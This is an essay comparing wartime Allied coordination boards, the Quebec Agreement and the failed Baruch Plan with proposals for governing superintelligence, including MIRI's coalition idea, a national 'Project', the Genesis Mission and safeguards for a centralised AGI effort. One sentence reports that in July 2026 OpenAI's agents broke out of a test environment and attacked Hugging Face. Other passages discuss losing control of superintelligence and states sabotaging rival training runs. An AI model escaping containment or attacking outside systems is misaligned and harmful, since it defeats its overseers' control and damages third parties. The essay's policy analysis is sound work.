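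Salter was describing his own work, and his claims need some discounting. The full system covered all food only from September 1918 and munitions only just before the Armistice in November. Britain was also the only member lending large numbers of ships to the others, and everyone knew it could enforce any programme it considered reasonable by refusing them. Salter himself says the real test would have come in 1919, when the United States was due to become a second lender and neither country could have dictated terms alone. Still, the Allies had more food in stock at the Armistice than a year earlier, despite having 2 million tons less shipping and a new American army to supply.

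Two days after the Armistice, Britain proposed turning the Transport Council into a general economic council to handle relief and reconstruction. The American government preferred to close the wartime bodies and build new ones where necessary. The Allies created a Supreme Economic Council in February 1919, three months after the Armistice, with largely the same people as members. German merchant ships lay idle until late March, and Salter believed that food could have reached Germany in January instead of April. The new body absorbed the Transport Council on 7 April.

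After the Armistice, the common danger was gone, and so was the shipping shortage that had given the Council its leverage. Europe now lacked money more than ships, so controlling shipping no longer brought control of anything else. A compute board could lose its leverage in the same way, even while the danger remained, if chips became plentiful and something else began to limit AI development.

### The Combined Boards of 1942 to 1945

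Within weeks of Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt and Churchill set up joint boards for munitions, raw materials and shipping. Boards for production and food followed in June 1942. Salter became the British member of the shipping board in Washington.

The boards' formal powers varied. Under the drafts in the U.S. State Department's *Joint Memorandum of the President and the Prime Minister* (1942), all British and American munitions would form a "common pool", and committees would advise on who received them. Any dispute over munitions would go to the president and the prime minister, who would have to agree. All parts of both governments had to carry out the raw materials board's recommendations, but the board had only one member from each country, so either could block a recommendation. Ships formed a pool only "in principle", and each country's shipping authority kept the executive power. Roosevelt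 instructed the production board to keep adjusting the two countries' combined output to military needs while protecting essential civilian supplies.

The American army quickly narrowed the civilian role. General George Marshall, its chief of staff, insisted that the munitions board work under the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint body of British and American commanders, because the distribution of weapons decided which campaigns were possible. The American armed services also refused to share control of most shipping with the shipping board, which was practically inactive by the spring of 1943.

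Canada won seats on the production and food boards but not on the munitions board. The other Dominions and India sent their production plans through London, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1942). The drafts required the boards only to "confer with" the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet Union received huge quantities of trucks, food, aircraft and metals under yearly agreements, but it had no seat, disclosed little about its own stocks and did not have to justify its requests as Britain did.

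### The British import crisis

Britain's imports fell from more than 50 million tons a year before the war to 23 million in 1942, less than the country was using. The American army historian Richard Leighton, in *U.S. Merchant Shipping and the British Import Crisis*, describes the dispute that followed. In November 1942 a British minister asked Washington for enough ships to raise imports to 27 million tons in 1943. American vessels would have to carry about 7 million of that. Roosevelt agreed in writing, apparently without consulting his military chiefs.

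The first American schedules provided ships for only 1.8 million tons of British imports in the first half of 1943, and officials soon reduced that to 1.15 million. Meanwhile, Britain was lending the United States ships for the campaign in North Africa. In January Churchill moved 52 of the 92 monthly sailings in the Indian Ocean to the Atlantic, so that Britain would not depend entirely on American promises. Those ships had also carried food and other necessities for civilians around the Indian Ocean, and Leighton finds that their removal contributed to the famine that broke out in Bengal later that year. The famine killed some two to three million people in India, which had no seat of its own on any of the boards.

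That same month the Allied leaders met at Casablanca and planned the year's campaigns. The officials who ran American merchant shipping did not attend, and the American general who did the calculations had outdated information about what Roosevelt had promised Britain. When the British pressed their claim in March, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that meeting it would cripple American operations overseas for the rest of the year. Roosevelt overruled them and gave Britain the ships, and the predicted damage did not occur.

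The boards were supposed to settle such questions on the evidence, but the president settled this one by what Leighton calls "informal, almost haphazard" means, after the two governments had worked from different figures for months. His decision was feasible because American shipyards built 19.2 million tons in 1943. According to Smith (2010), in *Postscript and conclusions*, American shipbuilding rescued the Allies from the worst effects of their quarrels, but Britain no longer won them. Britain had held the deciding vote in 1918 because it had spare ships, but by 1943 it was the United States that had ships to spare.

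American money mattered just as much. Under Lend-Lease, which Congress approved in March 1941, the United States sent its allies about $50 billion of supplies without asking for immediate payment, including $31 billion to Britain and its empire and $11 billion to the Soviet Union. Days after Germany surrendered in May 1945, President Truman cut shipments to the Soviet Union so abruptly that some ships turned back at sea, though he soon partly reversed the order. He ended the whole programme when Japan surrendered in August, and Britain had to negotiate a $3.75 billion loan to keep importing.

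The raw materials and production boards closed at the end of 1945. Food was still scarce in much of the world, so the food board lasted into 1946 and handed its work to a council with many more member countries.

### From shipping to coal and steel

Jean Monnet was the French member of Salter's Executive in 1918. Between the wars he was deputy head of the League of Nations, and he left convinced that cooperation would always be weak while any government could veto it. In the Second World War he worked for the British supply mission in Washington, where he pressed American officials to compare the Allies' total needs with their combined production in one balance sheet.

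Monnet got a chance to try something stronger in 1950. France feared that a revived German steel industry would let Germany rearm, and West Germany resented the occupying powers' controls on the Ruhr, its main coal and steel region. Monnet drafted a plan to put both countries' coal and steel under one authority, which the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, announced on 9 May. Schuman said it would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined, and the European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952 with Monnet as its first president.

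Companies kept their mines and mills, but the states pooled the power to regulate them. A nine-member High Authority could tax coal and steel production, demand information from companies, send inspectors to check it and fine those that broke the rules. Companies also had to submit large investment plans to it, so no member state could easily build up an arms industry in secret. Monnet kept Salter's habit of working from shared figures but reversed his rule about members' ties to their governments. Members of the High Authority could not take instructions from any government, and they could decide by majority.

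National governments still kept the most sensitive power. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, the High Authority asked to limit production and imports, and the member states' ministers refused. The Community nevertheless lasted until its treaty expired in 2002, far longer than any of the wartime boards. Some proposals for a joint AI project borrow its rules.

### Superintelligence as a common enemy

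The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, wants an international agreement to halt the advance of AI until people can build superintelligence safely. It expects that the United States and China would have to lead. In MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), the institute answers the obvious objection that the two are rivals. Rivals have often joined forces against something worse, it argues, and superintelligence is at least as serious a threat as the Nazis were. It gives seven examples:

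| Coalition | Rivals on the same side | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Hellenic League, 481–479 BC | Athens and Sparta | Persia |
| Holy League, 1571–1573 | Venice and Spain | Ottoman Empire |
| Crimean War alliance, 1854–1856 | Britain and France | Russia |
| Allies, 1914–1918 | Russia and Japan | Central Powers |
| Second United Front, 1936–1946 | Chinese Nationalists and Communists | Japan |
| Allies, 1939–1945 | Soviet Union and the Western powers | Axis |
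| Coalition against ISIS, 2014–2019 | United States and Iran; Turkey and Kurdish forces | Islamic State |

MIRI prefers this comparison to nuclear non-proliferation, which keeps a weapon from newcomers while the existing powers retain theirs. The halt it proposes would bind the superpowers too. It also thinks deterrence would fail because some governments or companies will want superintelligence too much to be deterred. A coalition's members would therefore have to make building it impossible, and acting together gives each of them the confidence to spend heavily on that. A halt should cost far less than the Second World War, which at its peak took more than 40% of the United States' annual output.

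MIRI concedes that the threat may not be clear, external or possible to defeat, but argues that the danger should become clearer with time and that it is not so hard to imagine a data centre full of superhuman minds as a hostile foreign power. It also accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat does.

The shipping crisis of 1917 suggests that governments may act too late if they wait for clear danger before coordinating. Ministers could count the ships they lost each month, yet they created the Allied Maritime Transport Council only after more than three years of war and seven months after the worst of the sinkings. The Allies survived the delay because shipyards could replace the ships, but governments might not be able to recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

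The lack of an external enemy seems to me a bigger problem than MIRI allows.

No Ally stood to gain from German submarines, but a government or company may hope to gain a great deal from superintelligence, so superintelligence would have supporters inside every member of the coalition. A reader who replied to MIRI on the forum LessWrong suggested that governments could cooperate without believing that superintelligence would escape control, because the fear of AGI that obeys a rival is enough. That fear could unite Washington and Beijing against third parties, but it would also give each of them a reason to keep racing the other.

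Rival powers fighting on the same side also shared little. Britain and the United States, which were already friends, showed each other their stocks and production plans but still spent months arguing from different figures. The Soviet Union took supplies and fought on its own front. MIRI itself describes the Iranian campaign against ISIS as a parallel one. Fighting the same enemy in parallel requires almost no trust, but under a halt the United States and China would have to let each other check their data centres. None of the seven coalitions is a good precedent for rivals accepting such checks.

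Duration is another difficulty, since MIRI says a halt might last decades. The longest coalition in its list nominally lasted ten years, and Chinese Nationalist troops were fighting their Communist partners by January 1941. Venice left the Holy League by making a separate peace, and Russia left the Allies the same way in the First World War. A successful halt would also produce no sinkings or invasions to remind members why they joined, so their belief in a continuing threat could fade.

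The Coal and Steel Community, which is not among MIRI's examples, comes closer in one respect, because its members accepted inspectors and a common authority out of fear of what they might build themselves. But West Germany was a defeated country under occupation, and joining freed it from harsher controls. Neither the United States nor China would get such favourable terms for giving up its independence.

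## Atomic weapons from wartime partnership to the failed plan for international control

In 1946, the United States offered to put its atomic industry under an international authority. At the time, its wartime pooling of atomic research with Britain was breaking down. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the offer for lessons that might apply to AI. They call it a rare case in which influential people in a country with a monopoly on a new weapon seriously considered giving up that monopoly.

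### The Manhattan Project and its contractors

Britain started the first concerted bomb programme but could not spare the resources for it in wartime, so it joined the American one as a junior partner. Roosevelt approved the American programme in late 1941. The Army took it over in 1942 as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves, who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon.

Companies and universities did most of the work on the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the bomb. The Army decided what the contractors would build, paid for it and owned the result. DuPont took a fee of one dollar and gave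 up any patents. People who call for an AI Manhattan Project usually have something like this in mind, with one government in charge and private firms under contract.

Groves divided the work so that most employees did not know what they were making. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The secrecy continued after the war and confused even the American government. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in January 1946 military planners assumed the country had 196 atomic bombs, when it had about seven.

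### What Britain and the United States agreed at Quebec

By early 1943 American officials were withholding information from the British, partly because they suspected Britain of wanting the technology for its post-war industry. Talks in London that July cleared up much of the misunderstanding, according to Fandom's *Quebec Agreement*. Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement in August. Its text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), uses the British code name "Tube Alloys" for the project and gives two reasons for cooperating: pooled brains and resources would finish the work sooner, and building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste materials. It has five articles:

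1. The two countries will never use the bomb against each other.
2. Neither will use it against anyone else without the other's consent. This gave Britain a veto, and in July 1945 it formally consented to the attack on Japan.
3. Neither will give information to others without the other's consent. The article shut out the Soviet Union, and also France, whose scientists had done some of the early research.
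4. Because the United States carries most of the production burden, its president will decide the terms on which Britain shares in any commercial benefits after the war.
5. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington will oversee the collaboration.

Three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian sat on the committee. Under their governments' control, they agreed a programme of work for the United States and Britain, allocated scarce materials and equipment, and settled disputes about the agreement. Committee members and their closest technical advisers could share all information with each other. Scientists could share information about their own part of the research, but the committee had to approve each exchange about the design and operation of large plants. British scientists therefore learned a great deal about bomb design at Los Alamos but little about making plutonium at Hanford.

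In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust, under the Combined Policy Committee, to buy uranium and thorium ore outside American and British territory, above all in the Belgian Congo. The two governments split the cost equally. Groves chaired the trust and wanted it to corner the world's high-grade ore, which he thought the Soviet Union lacked.

The agreement included no way to check that either side kept it. Working in the same laboratories partly made up for this, but also gave spies better access. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, passed information from the project to the Soviet Union.

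### How Congress ended the partnership

The Quebec Agreement did not say how long the collaboration would last. In a note of September 1944, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), Roosevelt and Churchill promised that full collaboration, military and commercial, would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. They also rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb and seek international control. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged both men to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, and in the note they ordered enquiries into his activities.

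Neither document was a treaty, and Congress had not approved either one. Roosevelt's officials kept the wartime promise secret from most policymakers, including Truman, who later ignored it.

In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. The act moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission and made it a serious crime to pass secret atomic information to foreigners, with no exception for Britain. It also banned exchanges about industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Britain's return to the partnership therefore depended partly on the international talks that had begun that June.

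British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb on their own. Britain still had a claim on half the Congo's uranium ore, which the Americans needed. In January 1948 it let the United States have the Congo's output for two years and gave up its veto over American use of the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of information. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, but close cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

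Britain gained more from the United States through uranium ore than through the agreement Roosevelt had signed, and still more through having its own weapons. Similarly, a country that sent researchers to an AI project on an ally's soil would have only a fragile right to be consulted, unless the host's legislature had approved that right or the junior partner kept something the host needed, such as part of the compute.

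### Why inspection alone seemed too weak

In December 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The State Department set up a committee to prepare an American position. Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, led it, and Groves was a member. The committee gave the main work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity authority. The others were Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, the chemical maker Monsanto and General Electric. Their work appeared in March 1946 as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

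The consultants first tried to design an inspection system for a ban on atomic weapons, but they concluded unanimously that inspection could not work as the only safeguard. A reactor that makes plutonium for electricity can also make it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what the owner intended. They would need to know as much as the engineers they watched, in a field that was changing quickly, and people that good would not want a job looking for bad faith. One type of uranium plant alone would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to track where scientists worked, probably including students. A government that suspected a rival of cheating would also have a strong reason to start cheating too.

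Barnard and colleagues proposed transferring the dangerous work to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would control all uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries and plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical research and some electricity generation.

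If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to follow the ore through refineries and reactors to find out whether any of it ends up in a bomb. Under a rule that only the Authority may mine, any other uranium mine is itself a violation. The report called this a "red light", and other governments would see it long before the ore became a weapon. Inspectors would still be necessary, but they would look for things that should not exist at all, which is much easier than judging how people use legal ones. They would also come from an organisation doing leading research, so they would recognise new methods.

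All this depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and on rich deposits of it being found in few places.

The Authority could not defend its plants against the country they were in. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others could seize similar ones on theirs. In effect, the plan would have given several powers the means to build bombs fairly quickly and relied on none of them wanting to be the first to do so.

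The weakest technical idea was "denaturing", mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element to make it unsuitable for bombs. The report relied on this to make licensed power reactors safe, though it noted that a determined country could reverse the process. Groves and other critics called denaturing impractical soon after the report was published, and Zaidi and Dafoe agree with them.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

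Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan, mainly because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch, who had led the wartime inquiry into rubber, refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He brought his own advisers, few of whom knew much about atomic energy. Among them was Ferdinand Eberstadt, who had designed the Controlled Materials Plan.

In a speech to the new commission on 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. The five great powers could normally veto any Security Council action, but he wanted no veto to protect a country that broke the atomic treaty. He warned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate.

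Baruch also said when the United States would stop making bombs, which the report had left open. Production would stop only after the countries had agreed on a control system, put it into effective operation and set the penalties.

Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later with a proposal that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out the controls.

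| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | By the Authority only | Private companies could keep a role | No international ownership |
| Plants making bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns the product | No international ownership |
| Existing American bombs | Left open | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
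| Response to violations | Other countries act on the warning | Fixed penalties, no veto | Each country punishes its own violators, veto stays |

Much of the argument that followed was about the veto, although it mattered little in practice. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, by war if necessary, regardless of the voting rules. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which made it hard for him to compromise.

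The commission voted on 30 December 1946. Ten countries supported the American principles and none opposed them, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune that the veto over punishment was the only major disagreement left. Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could take day-to-day decisions by majority, but the two sides still disagreed about what should come first. He wanted work on a ban to go ahead at once, while the majority wanted the ban inside a full control treaty. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it led to no agreement.

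The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American planners expected. One American war plan had assumed that the US monopoly would probably last until 1956. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

### Rival explanations of the failure

Critics at the time blamed the order of steps. Wallace argued that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and the secrecy of its uranium deposits. Baruch's plan asked it to give up both at the start, before the Americans had given up anything comparable. If the United States then withdrew, it would keep its bombs and know where the Soviet mines and laboratories were. The order the Soviets proposed was just as one-sided, because the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet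 Union was not building its own.

A fairer timetable might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think the deeper difficulty was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure American leaders would have looked to Soviet leaders like a mortal threat. Inspectors' reports could have served as a target list, and several American generals and writers did favour attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. The Americans also had a reason to avoid openness, since it would have revealed how few bombs they had.

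Other historians put more emphasis on Stalin's role. After Hiroshima he was fully committed to building a Soviet bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building the bomb. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

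American reluctance is just as well documented. Many officials thought the bomb gave them diplomatic leverage and made up for their shrinking army in Europe. They also saw little urgency because they believed the Soviet Union was many years behind, although the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years. Historians disagree about Baruch's motives. Shane Maddock mentions the view that Baruch designed his plan as an obvious propaganda ploy, while Zaidi and Dafoe suggest vanity, fear of Soviet cheating and a wish to protect private industry.

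Mistrust made agreement on international control harder. During 1945 and 1946 the former allies quarrelled over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring became public early in 1946. Katherine Sibley argues that atomic espionage damaged American trust, but Gregg Herken doubts that it had much effect on policy. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Truman was at first more open to cooperation than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life. If they are right, the change of president does not explain the failure.

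Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes and that better diplomacy would probably not have prevented it. That seems right, although they admit that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Stalin's determination to build a bomb would probably have been enough to defeat the plan. But Washington never tested it by offering to stop making bombs while the controls were being set up, and was unlikely to do so. Mistrust is a weaker explanation because it was partly a result of these two positions.

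### The campaign for a Baruch Plan for AI

Rufo Guerreschi, who runs the Trustless Computing Association, wants governments to attempt international control again, this time for AI. His June 2024 proposal, *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"*, would have as few as seven states begin drafting a treaty in an assembly modelled on the convention that wrote the American constitution. Richer and more populous states would have more votes at first, and the United States and China could join only if both did. The members would also build a joint AI laboratory, which together with the treaty organisation would cost at least $15 billion. The campaign has since adapted its pitch to the Trump presidency, according to a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

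Guerreschi blames the veto for the failure in 1946 and hopes that an assembly can get around it, but the vote that December suggests otherwise. Baruch won ten of the twelve votes, and his plan still failed because one of the two countries that abstained was building a bomb. An AI treaty without the United States or China could fail in the same way. The joint laboratory might also make the race worse, since Guerreschi accepts that it may have to try to reach superintelligence before others do. The 1946 Authority would have had a monopoly on dangerous work, whereas this laboratory would start as one more competitor.

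Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Later nuclear history gives this some support. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects plants that countries own themselves, which is close to what Lilienthal's consultants thought hopeless. The agency did not stop the superpowers' arms race, but together with the later non-proliferation treaty it has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine.

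The comparison with AI is strongest on the key input. One company in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier. The consultants' "red light" could therefore work for AI too. Governments could ban large unregistered clusters of chips, so that inspectors would not have to work out what the owner was training. They would still need reliable checks on the chips. A country cut off from chips would also have a strong reason to learn to make them, and governments could underestimate its ability to do so, as Groves underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could find.

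AI is much harder than atomic energy to divide into safe and dangerous parts. The nuclear power industry did not yet exist in 1946, so an international monopoly would have disrupted few businesses. AI is already in use throughout the economy, and the same data centres can serve ordinary customers and train a dangerous model. Training models to refuse harmful requests is roughly comparable to denaturing and has a similar weakness, because people who possess a model can often train the refusals away.

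The plan to balance plants among countries also fails for software. A government that seized a reactor in 1946 would have left the other reactors where they were, and everyone would have known about the seizure. A thief can copy a finished AI model, perhaps without anyone noticing. Spreading facilities among countries was meant to protect members in 1946, but it could expose them now, because having the Authority's laboratories in more countries would make theft easier.

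Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little extra advantage once a country can survive an attack and strike back. They see no such limit for AI, which would make it harder for a leader to decide that it has enough. The dangers of AI are also harder to picture than a destroyed city. But they think today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946.

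Truman could offer to transfer Hanford and Oak Ridge because the government owned them. Private companies own the leading AI models and most of the data centres, so even a president willing to make the same offer today would first need the companies' consent, or a law that took their property and paid their shareholders.

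## A single national AI project as the rival model

The American government could more easily make an offer like Truman's if it already controlled frontier AI, which private companies now own. Some Americans want the government to take control, but so that the United States can build AGI first and keep it to itself. Such a national project is the main rival to wartime-style coordination, and its supporters also draw on the history of the Second World War.

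### The case for "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a single national project in Situational Awareness (2024). He expected the United States to have some form of government AGI effort, which he called "The Project", by 2027 or 2028. He imagined a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, with the Pentagon as a customer, as it is for Boeing. The government would not have to nationalise the companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He presented this mainly as a forecast, but also gave reasons for wanting it.

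One argument for a single national project is security. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could keep its weights from Chinese intelligence once stealing them became China's top priority. A government could vet and monitor the researchers and guard the data centres. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a similar finding from the research organisation RAND, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights.

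Aschenbrenner also wants what he calls a sane chain of command. He thinks no chief executive or nonprofit board should control superintelligence, which would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence. Democracies put their armies under elected governments and do not keep nuclear weapons in check by letting companies have their own arsenals. He adds that the AI companies' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

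He argues that a project with a clear lead could use part of it to take safety precautions. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals, so one that stopped for six months to fix a safety problem would probably fall behind an American competitor. If the American companies merged, their nearest rival would be in China, and they could stop for longer without falling behind. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this reasoning, because in it a bigger lead leaves room for more precautions. But the extra time would disappear if China stole the weights or responded to the merger by speeding up.

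Aschenbrenner gives a hypothetical example of how hard the project's decisions would be. Safety tests on the newest model are ambiguous, and the project's leaders consider delaying the next training run by three months. Then they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He is confident that a government would handle this better than start-ups would, but not that it would handle it well.

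He would also bring in allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, under a pact like the Quebec Agreement. The way the United States treated Britain after 1945 suggests these allies should ask for firmer terms.

### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea in its *2024 Report to Congress*. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of 32 recommendations. The Commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest in the current system of priority orders.

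The DX rating descends from the priority ratings that failed in 1942, when too many orders carried the top grade. It might work better if only one project had it. But AI supplies include chips, power equipment and whole data centres, so many companies could soon claim it.

Critics objected that the Commission had little evidence that China was racing to AGI. The original Manhattan Project also began with fear of a rival, Germany, which never came close to building an atomic bomb. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* notes that Albert Einstein came to regret signing the 1939 letter that warned Roosevelt that Germany might build one.

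### What the Genesis Mission does

Congress has not created the programme the Commission wanted. The closest official use of the Manhattan Project comparison came on 24 November 2025, when President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The order put the Secretary of Energy in charge of building a shared platform for science that combines government supercomputers, scientific data, AI models trained for particular sciences, and laboratories where robots carry out experiments. The Secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. Much of the work depends on money from Congress. The mission has since adopted the goal of doubling the productivity of American research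 within a decade.

FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* gives the finances as they stood in late November 2026:

| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Committed |
| Companies and other industry partners | $2.5 billion | Committed, partly as compute and access to models |
| White House request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both houses of Congress |
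| Senate committee's draft for Genesis work in three offices | Up to $468 million | Awaiting a final compromise |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of one year's GDP today would be around $120 billion, and the agencies' commitments to Genesis come to about 4% of that. Other research budgets may shrink. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. The proposed cut is nearly as large as everything the agencies have committed to Genesis. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

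Japan became the Genesis Mission's first foreign partner in June 2026. Each country plans to contribute $500 million over five years, if its legislature provides the money, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). Eleven joint teams will work on subjects such as fusion, biotechnology and quantum computing. Each country is to give the other's researchers the same permissions as its own, but FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* reports that the two governments were still discussing how to share important data. The partners hope to stay ahead of China, according to *Japan, U.S. to Collaborate on AI-Driven Scientific Development*.

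Genesis applies AI to science and does not try to build AGI. The 12 projects in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) include a simulation of a fusion device, tools for designing enzymes, and chips that can survive in space. "Super Intelligence" in the title is just the government's new name for AI. Genesis also has a military side, and MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* mentions work on parts for nuclear weapons. AI companies take part as partners, and the order does not merge them or limit what they train.

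Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, to push Washington towards The Project. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The government's main steps since then have been the voluntary accord of September and a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and is not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. But Clayton shares the Commission's priorities. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The dates Aschenbrenner predicted have not passed, but so far the government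 has encouraged the companies' race without taking it over.

### Safeguards for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but proposes seven safeguards in case it does. The safeguards that would most directly restrain the project concern information, pauses and an independent board.

Technical staff would probably be the first to notice a dangerous capability, perhaps before training finished. They would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list. They would also report each time the project multiplied its effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, by a set factor. Hastings-Woodhouse found that, under company policies, OpenAI tested its models at every twofold increase, Anthropic at every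 fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would trigger six, three and two reports respectively under those rules.

Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with their managers about safety could raise the matter anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve the dispute.

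The level of risk that triggers a report should be well below the level that triggers a pause, so that leaders have time to act. Both technical staff and leaders could start an emergency pause. The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints until its staff had made a positive case that the next stage was safe.

The board would consist of technical experts, and Congress would give it legal power to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model or giving AI models wider permissions. It would therefore be stronger than the War Production Board, whose members could only advise Nelson. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

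These rules would be better than having no formal way to slow or stop the project. But the government enforcing them would also own the project and want it to win. If China were close behind, a board that ordered a pause would face strong pressure to reverse it. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to reduce that pressure by asking the project to keep open the option of abandoning the race, prepare for talks with adversaries and develop verification technology.

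A project that did win would also need a plan for using its advantage without resorting to violence, violating other states' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this may be impossible.

### Whether rivals would sabotage the project

Retaliation might come before the project had won anything. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on this possibility, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Their reasoning goes as follows:

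1. One state starts an AI project that might give it dominance over the others.
2. Its rivals stand to lose whether or not the project goes to plan. If the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can threaten its rivals' survival.
3. The rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project. They could secretly spoil a training run, hack the data centres or bomb them.
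4. The state expects this and does not try for dominance.

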